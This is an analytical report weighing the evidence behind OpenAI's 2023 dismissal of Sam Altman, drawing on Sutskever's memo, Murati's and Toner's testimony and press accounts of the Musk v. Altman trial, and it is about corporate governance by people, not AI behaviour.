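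Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, gave a different account in a June 2024 New York Times article that NZ Herald republished. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased, and that others had told him Microsoft did so without the DSB's approval. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this. He said the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the DSB had reviewed and approved Microsoft's first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023.

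Hagey's account, published nine months later, contradicts Shaw's denial. Microsoft's earlier statement to Semafor is easier to reconcile with Hagey's account, because a company that began testing older models in 2020 could have switched to GPT-4 two years later. Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" also does not fit well with Microsoft's description of a joint review process that began in 2021, although the committee may have changed its name.

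The allegation of an unapproved test is therefore plausible, but it is unclear how many people it came from. Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him, and Hagey relied on insiders who may have included the same colleagues. A log of which model Microsoft's servers were running in India in late 2022 would be better evidence than either account.

The complaint against Altman is that he did not tell the directors about the test. Proving this would also require showing that he knew about the test and knew that it lacked approval. Zvi writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run it, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, working from the same account, says only that he failed to tell the board. The difference matters because giving permission in advance would make him responsible for the breach as well as for not telling the board. Lopatto and Bloomberg Government reported no answer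 from him on India either.

The nonprofit board probably could not have stopped the test even if it had known, since the test was Microsoft's. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4, and Microsoft went ahead. If Microsoft was willing to disregard OpenAI's technical advice, a letter of concern from OpenAI's directors might not have slowed it down. The directors would have needed a contractual right to withhold the model, and they would have to have been willing to use it against OpenAI's largest backer.

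Kokotajlo's account supports the same conclusion. He said that the DSB learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely. If he is right, a committee whose purpose was to review such releases had the information it needed and did not act. His account, too, is partly hearsay, but it is a reason not to assume that the directors lacked only information.

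OpenAI concluded its $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, shortly after the alleged test. If someone had told the directors before the deal was done, a breach of the joint safety process would also have given them good reason to ask for stricter terms, or at least for a promise that it would not happen again.

### Toner's paper and the attempt to remove her

In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published a paper for policymakers about how AI companies can show that they take safety seriously through actions that require sacrifice. It criticized OpenAI in places and was kinder to Anthropic. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's use of data at the time, so criticism from one of its directors was unwelcome.

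Toner said in the interview that after the paper appeared, Altman "started lying" to other directors to try to force her out. She said the paper's content had nothing to do with his dismissal. The directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him, she said, and his reaction further damaged their trust in him.

According to Zvi's summary of Hagey's account, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board because of the paper, but McCauley had not said this. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported a milder version, based on unnamed sources, in which directors compared notes on their separate conversations with Altman and concluded that he had left one of them with a misleading impression of another's opinion.

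The two versions describe different failures of candor. In Hagey's, Altman made a false statement about a colleague. The earlier report would also be consistent with a half-truth, for example if McCauley had expressed some annoyance about the paper and Altman made it sound as if she wanted Toner to go. Determining which version is right would require knowing exactly what McCauley told Altman and what Altman told Sutskever.

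The allegation depends on the accounts of both Sutskever, who knew what Altman had told him, and McCauley, who knew what she had said. Neither could have detected the falsehood alone. Toner took part in neither conversation, so her confident use of the word "lying" is based on what the other two told her. The directors have not published the notes of their discussions, which would be valuable evidence because they were written within days of the events.

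Sutskever's testimony partly supports Altman's side. In his October 2025 deposition, he recalled that Toner's article praised Anthropic, and he said it was strange of her to publish it. He called doing so while she was an OpenAI director "not far from obviously inappropriate". He said he had discussed her possible departure from the board with at least Altman, and had supported it "at least at one point". When OpenAI's lawyer asked what he and Altman had said, he could not remember the specifics.

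Sutskever criticized Toner even though he had voted to fire Altman a few weeks after the paper appeared. By the time of the deposition, he had less reason to oppose Altman, because he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his legal fees. His evidence still makes it hard to dismiss Altman's objection to the paper as a pretext. A chief executive may properly argue that a director has harmed the company and should go, but the complaint against Altman is that he misreported a third director's opinion to win the argument.

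McCauley's supposed opinion mattered because removing a director took four of the six votes. If Brockman sided with Altman, as seems likely, and Sutskever joined them, they would have needed only one more vote, which McCauley could have provided. A false report of her view could have persuaded Sutskever that the matter was almost settled. But the report alone could not have removed Toner, because McCauley or D'Angelo would still have had to agree in writing.

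Even without Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley could have dismissed Altman, since three votes would have been enough on a board of five. The greater danger to his opponents was that the empty seats would go to directors friendly to him. With Toner gone, a few such appointments would have ended their majority and their power to fire him.

The dispute was therefore about who would control the board, and no product or deal depended directly on it. Accurate information would have protected the directors' ability to overrule Altman later, but it may have come too late to affect his relationship with Sutskever. Toner testified that the discussions about firing Altman began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns of his own.

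## Sutskever's memo and what he said about it under oath

The concerns that Sutskever brought to Toner became a 52-page memo, which he sent to the three independent directors in autumn 2023. He has testified about it twice, in a deposition in San Francisco on 1 October 2025 and before the jury on 11 May 2026. No other known document gave the directors so much detail about Altman before they voted. But Sutskever had not witnessed much of what he described. He testified that most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had believed her without checking.

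### How the memo came about

Before he wrote the memo, Sutskever told the independent directors what he thought of Altman, and they were concerned. He testified that "either Adam or the three of them together" then asked him to collect supporting screenshots. He thought the request had most likely come from Adam D'Angelo, but he could not remember when, and he recalled the wording only roughly, as a question about whether he had screenshots.

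The directors were sensible to want documents, but they asked for material to support a charge they had already heard, so Sutskever assembled the case for one side. He said he had been "pretty careful" about what he included and wanted to build up a picture from many small pieces of evidence. He told Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, that he had thought "termination" was the appropriate action.

Altman and Brockman were directors too, but Sutskever did not send them the memo. He feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He used a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. When Molo asked what harm a leak would do, Sutskever cited only "a generalized concern".

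Secrecy was a reasonable precaution against a chief executive who, by Toner's account, was already trying to get one of his critics off the board. But it also meant that Altman could not correct any errors before the directors acted. Sutskever thought he had probably shown the final version of the memo to Murati, its main source, although he had no definite memory of doing so. He said that nobody else at OpenAI saw it before he sent it.

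### What the memo contains

The public knows the memo mostly through the passages lawyers read aloud at the deposition. They asked Sutskever about roughly a dozen of its 52 pages, often only about a heading or a couple of sentences. His lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, had marked the session highly confidential, and at the end she told the other lawyers they had agreed to return their copies of the memo within three days.

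In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman that drew on Sutskever's memos and on notes by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI research executive who co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of the papers as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei's notes could be useful as a source that did not depend on Murati, but he now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

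The memo's best-known phrase is that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". According to Tech Brew, the opening page has a heading about a consistent pattern, followed by a list whose first item is "Lying". Molo read the page aloud as one sentence. The other two charges in it concerned how Altman managed people: that he undermined his executives and set them against one another.

The sections that came up at the deposition fit that description. Sutskever titled one "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason was Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive with a legal background, and the DSB was the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Another section, "Pitting People Against Each Other", covered disputes between named colleagues. A third described "subtle retaliation" by Altman after Murati gave him critical feedback, and included her written review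 of him.

Nearly all of these examples are about what Altman said or did to his executives, whereas the board publicly accused him of not being candid with the directors. If a chief executive lies to his head of technology about a safety review, directors have good reason to doubt what he tells them, but they are still inferring this from how he treated someone else. The memo is better evidence of why the directors stopped trusting Altman than of any particular thing he hid from them.

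### The memo about Brockman

Sutskever also wrote a similar memo criticizing Greg Brockman and sent it to the board. Much less is known about it. At the deposition, Sutskever said his lawyers had a copy. Molo complained that nobody had given it to Musk's side. Agnolucci replied that Musk's lawyers had known it existed and never asked for it.

In October 2025 a magistrate judge, Thomas Hixson, sided with Musk and ordered Sutskever to produce the memo, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025). Hixson reasoned that outsiders had known only that the memo was "self-deleting", so Musk's lawyers had no reason to think a copy survived until Sutskever told them. MLex's summary calls Brockman the memo's author, but Sutskever testified that he wrote it. According to Calcalist, Hixson later declined to start contempt proceedings against Sutskever,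 because the first order had set no deadline, and gave him until 5 November to produce it.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order on 31 October. She wrote in her ruling, quoted in MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025), that the board had reviewed the memo before firing Altman. The memo may therefore help explain why the directors removed Brockman from the board on the same day but wanted him to stay at the company. The order to give the memo to the other side's lawyers did not make it public, and accounts of the rulings don't quote from it. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether Sutskever had better sources for his complaints about Brockman than for those about Altman.

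### Where the evidence came from

A screenshot is good evidence that someone wrote a message but weaker evidence that the message was true, and it leaves out whatever the writer said before and after. Whoever chooses the screenshots also decides which conversations the reader sees, and in this case that was mainly Murati. Sutskever thought that even a set of text messages between Altman and Brockman had come from her, though at first he could not remember how he had got them.

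Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, went through the memo section by section and asked Sutskever whom he had spoken to. The section on the safety review accused Altman of misreporting Kwon's opinion, but Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon about it. Eddy asked whether Kwon had in fact been disturbed by his discussions with Altman. "I got this information from Mira, and I believed it," Sutskever answered. He could not remember whether Kwon had been general counsel at the time.

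He had not spoken to Diane Yoon either. She led OpenAI's human resources team and, according to the memo, had been present at meetings between Murati and Altman. Yoon could have told the directors whether Altman's behaviour there looked like retaliation to her. Sutskever had named Peter Welinder, another OpenAI executive, as a witness to other events, but as far as Sutskever knew, no director, including himself, had talked to Welinder.

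Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors might want to talk to certain people, including two research staff, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had done so, and he recalled no discussion with the other directors about it. The independent directors may have made inquiries without telling him. If they did not, they skipped a check that he had suggested.

When Eddy asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me." He did not give the obvious excuse, that they all worked for Altman and any of them might have warned him. He described the whole process before the firing as rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters".

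Sutskever gave his most quoted answers when Eddy asked about GPT-4 Turbo, the model discussed in the section about Kwon. He did not know whether it had gone through the DSB. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed a review, but now realized that his knowledge was only second-hand. When Eddy asked if he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He added that second-hand knowledge can be very useful but is "an invitation for further investigation".

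In this exchange, Sutskever became less confident in a claim he realized he had never checked, which was reasonable even though he had found nothing to contradict it. He did not withdraw the accusation or say that Murati had misled him. Eddy asked about only one episode, so Sutskever's answer did not reaffirm the memo as a whole.

Murati has since given her own account of that episode under oath, as Dupré reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Her testimony is better evidence than Sutskever's retelling, which adds nothing to it. Murati's testimony, her screenshots and Sutskever's memo amount to a single source for this claim, because all three rely on her.

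### The claim about Y Combinator

On the second page of the memo, Sutskever told the directors that Altman "was pushed out from YC for similar behaviors", referring to the start-up incubator Y Combinator. He wrote that Altman had managed the incubator badly by "creating chaos, starting lots of new projects, pitting people against each other".

Eddy asked where this claim had come from. Sutskever got it from Murati, who was describing a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. The claim passed through at least two people before it reached the memo, and more if Lightcap was also repeating what someone had told him. Any of them could have dropped a qualification or added an interpretation, and nobody compared the memo's wording with what Lightcap had said.

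The claim is that Altman left Y Combinator under pressure, and that the reason was the same behaviour Sutskever complained about at OpenAI. Paul Graham has said that Altman had to choose between two jobs but was welcome to stay, which partly fits the first part of the claim but is hard to reconcile with the second. Tech Brew reports that Altman maintains Y Combinator never fired him. It also summarises a New Yorker report that people at his earlier companies, including Y Combinator, had repeatedly tried to push him out.

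The second part mattered more to the directors. A chief executive who leaves a job under pressure has not necessarily done anything wrong. But if two organisations had separately found that Altman set people against each other, each finding would have made the other more believable, and the directors would have found it harder to blame the trouble at OpenAI on a clash of personalities. However, the claim about Y Combinator came through Murati, who also supplied most of the complaints about OpenAI. Toner later said in public that Altman had been fired from Y Combinator, but she had received the memo and seen the press reports, so her statement does not confirm the claim either.

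The directors could have checked this fairly easily. Lightcap worked at OpenAI, and Graham and other Y Combinator partners had first-hand knowledge of Altman's departure. A director could have asked about it without mentioning any plan to fire Altman, although he might still have heard about the question.

The next claim on the same page had a similar weakness. Sutskever wrote that his understanding was that Brockman, too, "was essentially fired" from an earlier job at the payments company Stripe. He testified that Murati had told him this and that he had not asked Brockman about it. No evidence from Stripe or Brockman supported the claim, and it should not count against Brockman.

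### What Sutskever saw himself

Sutskever did have direct knowledge of one episode, which involved Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher. In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying, of undermining Murati and Sutskever, and of setting Pachocki against Sutskever. When Eddy asked what the lie was, Sutskever replied that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run".

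Sutskever knows firsthand what Altman told him. Unless he was present when Altman spoke to Pachocki, he must have heard about that conversation directly from Pachocki, who was an obvious witness for the directors to approach. The episode also bears more directly on the charge of poor candor than most of the memo does, because if Altman misinformed Sutskever about how the company would be run, he misinformed a director.

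The account still does not prove that Altman lied. He might have changed his mind between the two conversations, or told each man about the part of a compromise that he would like. When Eddy asked whether Sutskever had perceived the conflicting statements as lying, Agnolucci objected that the questions were close to harassment. The lawyers argued, and Eddy moved on without an answer. Pachocki resigned from OpenAI on the day the board fired Altman, which suggests that he did not feel Altman had deceived him, though he may have had other reasons for resigning.

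Sutskever, the chief scientist, was also a party to this dispute. He complained that Altman had undermined him in his relations with another leading researcher. Being involved meant he knew more about this dispute than about Murati's, but it also gave him a grievance.

Sutskever's charges were broad enough to include an older dispute. While Dario Amodei was still at OpenAI, he had wanted to run all of its research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. At the deposition, Sutskever said he did not know the exact conditions but had the sense that they were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright. The complaint is plausible, but it concerns indecision rather than deception. A related complaint, that Altman had set Amodei's sister Daniela against Murati, again came from Murati. Both Amodeis had left OpenAI by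 early 2021, so the directors were reading about events more than two years old.

### The year before the vote

At the trial, Sutskever confirmed that he had written the memo and that it accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Fortune (2026) reported that he had told the directors this behaviour was causing the company to lose trust and productivity. *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Sutskever said he voted to fire Altman because of long-standing concerns about Altman's truthfulness and management style. He also testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe artificial general intelligence.

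News organisations disagreed about what Sutskever had been doing in the year before the firing. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had been collecting evidence for about a year and thinking about removing Altman for at least that long. Wang (2026) wrote in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that Sutskever had had concerns for about a year, while a CNN report on the same page said he had gathered evidence for "months". Bloomberg Government reported that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year.

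When Eddy asked how long he had been considering Altman's removal, Sutskever said at least a year, but his deposition makes it much more likely that he spent that time thinking about it than collecting evidence. He rejected the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible for most of that time. He was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened through the departures of 2023. He collected the screenshots only after the independent directors asked for them, and in 2023 he did not often talk to Toner or McCauley before he raised Altman's management with Toner. He may have kept some material earlier, but he did not describe a year-long investigation.

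The rest of Sutskever's testimony fits a year of private doubt followed by a quick request for screenshots. A year spent gathering proof would suggest that he had time to test what he heard, which would make his failure to call Kwon or Lightcap harder to understand. His doubts may have been well founded, but he had largely made up his mind about Altman before he assembled the memo. He then turned for support to a colleague with whom, Reuters reported, he had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

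Sutskever thought Altman should go for about a year without proposing it, because he expected to lose the vote. The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman throughout that time, but as far as Sutskever could see, most directors were unwilling to consider it. That changed only because some directors resigned for reasons unrelated to Altman's conduct.

### Sutskever's financial interest

Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026) describes Sutskever as one of OpenAI's largest individual shareholders. He had about $4 billion in vested shares when the board fired Altman, according to the technology journalist Alex Heath. He told the jury that his stake was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion by the time he testified.

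Sutskever at first refused to disclose those figures. At his deposition in October 2025, he agreed that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that it had grown since he left the company in 2024, but on Agnolucci's instructions he would not say how large it was. Musk's lawyers argued that the interest might bias his testimony. The Logic reported that the court rejected his claim that the details were private and ordered him to disclose them.

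Molo also asked who was paying for Sutskever's lawyers. Sutskever said he had received no bills and thought OpenAI was probably paying, "because I don't know who else it would be". He denied discussing the lawsuit or the deposition with anyone at the company. He said he received no other financial benefit from it.

Most of this gave Sutskever a reason to protect OpenAI in 2025 and 2026. A verdict against the company could have cost him billions of dollars, and Altman's success as chief executive had helped raise the value of Sutskever's shares. Sutskever also runs Safe Superintelligence, an AI start-up that could gain from trouble at a competitor, so his interests were mixed. Still, when he confirmed to the jury that he had accused Altman of habitual lying, he helped the side that wanted to unwind OpenAI's business. That makes it more likely that he believed the accusation when he wrote it.

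His 2023 vote to dismiss a popular chief executive is also evidence that he was sincere, because it put billions of dollars of his own wealth at risk, although he testified that he was not worried about his equity that weekend. But he could have sincerely believed things he had heard only from others.

The admissions about his sources need more caution, because they helped OpenAI and he made them in answer to its lawyer. But they were also embarrassing for Sutskever, who had to say under oath that he had urged firing a chief executive without making basic checks. They were also specific enough that Kwon, Lightcap or Yoon could have contradicted him if he had questioned them in 2023.

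## Murati's concerns and her part in the events

Mira Murati first put her complaints about Altman in writing in September 2022, more than a year before the board fired him. In 2023 she repeated her concerns to the directors and gave Sutskever most of the screenshots for his memo. Within days of the firing, she was working to bring Altman back. She left OpenAI in September 2024 and later founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reports that lawyers took her deposition in 2025. The jury watched parts of it on 6 May 2026.

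Much of the case against Altman came through Murati, so her reliability affects most of it. She testified that he had deceived her and that she had wanted him to stay, which makes her an awkward witness for both sides.

### The document of September 2022

On 30 September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Murati wrote a list of complaints about how Altman ran the company. Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that she apparently gave it to him directly. Murati wrote that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals was causing "chaos and churn". She also wrote that OpenAI talked about focus but in practice tried to do everything fast, because she and her colleagues were always under pressure to change priorities and move people around.

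She also objected to hearing about Altman's concerns from other people. He often told her that some team or person was failing, but also that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong, which seemed contradictory. She asked him to "get informed", propose changes through official channels, and come straight to her when he was unsure how things were going.

Murati wrote in the document that the goal people at OpenAI cited most was a revenue target of $100 million, and that Altman did not care how the company reached it. As directors of a charity, the board members had an obvious interest in knowing whether their chief executive thought this. But this is Murati's summary of his view, and she may have meant only that he did not mind which products or customers brought in the money. Field quotes nothing from the document about safety reviews.

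The document is valuable evidence because Murati wrote it long before Sutskever assembled his memo, and so cannot have shaped it to fit the charge the board later made. She also addressed her criticism to Altman himself, which gave him a chance to answer or to change. It is still one side of a disagreement between an executive and her boss, and some of her proposed remedies would have strengthened her own position.

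### What reached the directors

One of Murati's later complaints, according to Zvi's summary of Hagey's account, was that Greg Brockman reported to her but went around her to Altman whenever he disagreed with her. After she raised such problems with Altman, he began bringing the head of human resources to his one-to-one meetings with her. He stopped when she told him she would not share her feedback with the board.

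If that is accurate, it matters more to the board's position than anything in the 2022 document. Directors who cannot rely on a chief executive's candor need other executives to talk to them, and Murati, the second most important source of information about the company's technology, was promising to keep quiet. There is also a possible innocent explanation: a manager who has received a serious written complaint may sensibly want a witness at later meetings, and Altman may have stopped bringing one because he and Murati had settled their differences. Only Murati, Altman and the head of human resources, Diane Yoon, were in a position to say which explanation was correct.

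Murati eventually talked to the directors. By her account, they asked her for feedback on Altman, and she gave them the same feedback she had already given him. Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told the directors had added significantly to the directors' own concerns.

Murati's part in the events became public in March 2024, when The New York Times reported it. Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024) recalls it as a "pivotal role." The newspaper's sources said she had written Altman a private memo questioning his leadership and had shared her concerns with the board. She had described him as winning colleagues over to his decisions and undermining those who challenged him or took too long to decide. The directors had feared that executives such as Murati and Sutskever would leave because of him.

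Murati replied within days. She confirmed that she had given the directors feedback but denied supporting their decision, so the headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved in Sam Altman's firing* (2024) overstates her denial. "I fought the actions aggressively and we all worked to bring Sam back," she wrote to colleagues. She called her relationship with Altman "strong and productive" and accused former directors of using her as a scapegoat to save face.

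Her sworn testimony is harder to reconcile with a "strong and productive" relationship. Dupré reports that when a lawyer asked whether she had found Altman candid, truthful and honest by the autumn of 2023, she answered, "Not always." She agreed that he had undermined her as chief technology officer and had set executives against one another. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her main concern, that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

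In March 2024 Murati still worked for Altman, and the board had just reinstated him as a director, so she had strong reason to make the relationship sound better than it was. Where her statement and her deposition differ in tone, the deposition deserves more weight, because she was under oath and because the 2022 document shows that the friction was real. The two accounts are largely consistent on the facts, though. According to both, she criticised Altman to the directors but did not want them to remove him.

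### The GPT-4 Turbo review

The most specific deception Murati described concerned a safety review. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the joint review committee with Microsoft. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

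Murati had not taken Altman's word for it at the time. She asked Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she found "misalignment" between the two men, and that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the DSB reviewed the model.

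Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer, seems to have supported Murati's account. According to Zvi's summary of Hagey's account, he said he had not told Altman any such thing. Windows Central, drawing on the same reporting, writes that the company's lead counsel "refuted the allegations", which could be read as a defence of Altman. Zvi's version is clearer and agrees with Murati's testimony.

Kwon's denial makes this allegation better supported than most of those in Sutskever's memo. Sutskever relied solely on Murati's account, but Kwon knew firsthand what legal advice he had given. Kwon also had little to gain by contradicting OpenAI's chief executive, since he stayed at the company and is now its chief strategy officer. However, his denial became public through Murati and Hagey, and sworn testimony from Kwon himself would be stronger evidence.

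Altman does not appear to have answered the charge. Neither Lopatto nor Bloomberg Government reported a reply from him at the trial. When The Verge asked him why he thought the board had lost trust in him, he said this "will be a better question for them".

Without Altman's version, an honest mistake remains possible. Another lawyer at the company might have advised him, or he might have mistaken a tentative opinion from Kwon for a final decision. Windows Central describes a screenshot, purportedly from Murati's Slack channel, in which Altman indicated that the lawyers saw no need for a review. If Altman wrote the message in the screenshot, it would largely settle what he claimed, but if the screenshot shows Murati's description of a conversation, it adds little to her testimony except an earlier date.

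It is also uncertain whether the rules required a review. Murati acted to be safe, which suggests that Kwon had not told her a review was compulsory, only that he had not ruled one out. Zvi, who is harsh about Altman, thinks skipping the DSB for this model would have been "not crazy" and objects only to the false claim about the lawyers. He writes as though OpenAI did skip the review, but Murati is the better source on that because she arranged it, and the DSB's records could confirm her account.

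If Murati's account is right, OpenAI reviewed a model that Altman had said was exempt from review. But this check worked because one senior executive doubted what her boss told her, knew whom to ask, and had enough standing to insist. A junior employee who heard the same thing from Altman might well have gone ahead with the release.

Murati did not describe Altman trying to stop the review once she had decided on it, so the episode does not show whether the review would have gone ahead against a direct order from him. In the testimony that reporters quoted, she also did not say whether the DSB asked for any change to the model.

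There is no sign that the nonprofit board did anything about the episode. The independent directors knew of it by the autumn of 2023 at the latest, because Sutskever devoted a section of his memo to it, but by then they were considering whether to dismiss Altman. A smaller step would have been to have the DSB report to them directly, or to require Kwon to tell them whenever his department exempted a model. Both arrangements would have been easy to set up, and neither would have depended on Altman's candor or Murati's suspicion, so the board could still have relied on them after she left.

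Murati saw this as a dispute about management rather than safety, and testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". She had a very hard job in a complex organisation, and she was asking him to lead clearly and not to undermine her. She seems to have seen a false statement about a safety review as one more case of Altman making that job harder.

Her description is good evidence that she was not trying to slow down OpenAI's products and did not go to the directors to defend the charity's mission. It is weaker evidence of how serious the episode was, in which a model nearly avoided a safety review because of a legal opinion that the lawyer had apparently never given.

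### After the firing

The board removed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive in the same document. According to a passage from Hagey's book that Reece (2025) quotes on his blog, the directors had "banked on" her to calm the employees while they looked for a new chief executive. They felt unable to reveal that some of their most detailed evidence had come from her. Zvi adds that when they asked Murati to take over, they did not tell even her why they had fired Altman. He finds this hard to explain, since protecting a source does not require keeping secrets from her.

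The plan therefore depended on Murati, and the directors had not made sure of her support. Murati testified that she pressed them for a fuller justification. Toner's account of the same reluctance was harsher. She testified that Murati did not want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and did not seem to understand, "either willfully or not", that she could do much of this herself. Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow", Toner said, and did not realise "that she was the wind". Toner called her "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive", and said she had no interest in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the firing.

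Toner has a reason to favour this account, because it shifts some of the blame for the failed dismissal from the directors to Murati, their appointee. Murati's text messages support part of it. On Sunday 19 November the board issued a statement standing by its decision, and Murati told Microsoft's Satya Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently meaning that statement. The index of trial exhibits on Hugging Face lists the same five pages of her texts with Nadella, from 17 to 21 November, as evidence from both Musk's lawyers and the defence.

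By Sunday evening, however, Murati was openly on Altman's side. The board had made her interim chief executive when it removed him, and she used the job to try to reverse his removal. Over 14 hours that night and the next morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages about whether he could return. When he asked whether the director Adam D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, she said yes.

During the night Murati kept Altman informed about the directors' thinking. When he asked whether things were going in a good or bad direction, she replied that it was "very bad" (Fortune, 2026). He asked to join the meeting, but she told him the directors did not want him there. He said he was still willing to walk away if that would help. She told him that the board wanted another chief executive in place that night, "not me", and that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

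Murati told Altman in a message that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons", including their problems with him and why he could not be chief executive. She still wanted him back after hearing them, so the directors' earlier silence may not fully explain why she turned against them. An explanation on Friday might have had more effect than one on Sunday night, when she had already committed herself and most of the staff were backing Altman.

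She also told him that the directors did not care "if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence). The message is weak evidence of what the directors said, because Murati was paraphrasing her opponents to an ally in the middle of the night. If accurate, it suggests they feared what he might do with the technology, and not only how he treated colleagues.

On the Monday, Murati told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that "we" were close to getting the board to resign and that Sutskever had signed "our petition". The petition was the employees' letter, which more than 750 people signed, with Murati's name first. It criticised the board for replacing her as interim chief executive, a job that, by Toner's account, she had hesitated to accept.

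Neither Murati nor the directors had told the staff that some of the strongest evidence against Altman came from her. Most of the employees who signed the letter below her name almost certainly didn't know this. Toner may be right that they would have reacted differently if Murati had told them, but many had other reasons to want Altman back, and they might instead have lost confidence in Murati.

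### Can she have been right both times?

Murati gave her fullest explanation at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco on 4 June 2026. *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, relays her remarks from Bloomberg. She said that once she realised the decision might break up the company, she felt she had to act fast, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not. The weekend looked chaotic from outside, she said, but she had always been clear that OpenAI needed continuity, stability and its team back at work.

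Murati may remember herself as more clear-sighted than she was, but her fear for the company was genuine at the time. That Monday she asked Nadella to make a public statement to hold the staff together, so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In her deposition, recorded a year before the conference, she spoke of a "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

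This defence is partly circular. Murati gives the danger to the company as her reason for bringing Altman back, but she helped create that danger. It came mainly from the employees' threat to leave, which she was the first to sign. She did not cause the staff's anger, and they might have left whatever she did. But her forecast that OpenAI would have collapsed without Altman assumes that she, as interim chief executive, would not support the board.

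Murati's support for Altman's return does little to weaken her evidence about his honesty. She would have wanted him back if he had not misled her about GPT-4 Turbo, and she could easily have wanted him back even if he had, if she thought the company would otherwise collapse. Because her support was likely in either case, it barely changes the odds that her account is true. Her 2022 complaints and Kwon's denial still count as evidence regardless of whom she backed in November 2023.

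Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, so she presumably did not believe his deceptions made him unfit for the job. The directors relied on a witness who accepted much of their evidence but rejected their conclusion. They were entitled to use her evidence and reach a different conclusion, because a chief technology officer can work around a boss she does not fully trust, for example by calling the general counsel, while part-time directors mostly cannot. But before voting, they should have found out whether she agreed with them.

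Murati's testimony was probably not driven by a wish to damage Altman, although by the time of her deposition she ran a company that competed with OpenAI. She told the jury that she wanted him to keep his job and that the board's decision put the company at risk, and both answers helped OpenAI's case. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that she argued at the San Francisco conference that the AI industry has too few structural checks. The GPT-4 Turbo review supports her argument, because the formal procedure would not have caught the model if she had believed what Altman told her.

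## The WilmerHale review and whether the dispute was about safety

Lawyers at WilmerHale, the firm that the new board hired in December 2023, have probably seen more evidence about Altman's dismissal than anyone else. OpenAI published their conclusions in a summary of about 400 words, which both Altman's defenders and his critics have quoted. According to one sentence in it, the directors did not fire Altman over product safety or the pace of development. If that is right, we may learn little from the crisis about whether they could have held back a product.

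### Three months of work and a short summary

The Special Committee's two members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, interviewed "several leading law firms" before choosing WilmerHale lawyers Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). Taylor promised "an effective and timely review". The review took three months, from 8 December 2023 to 8 March 2024.

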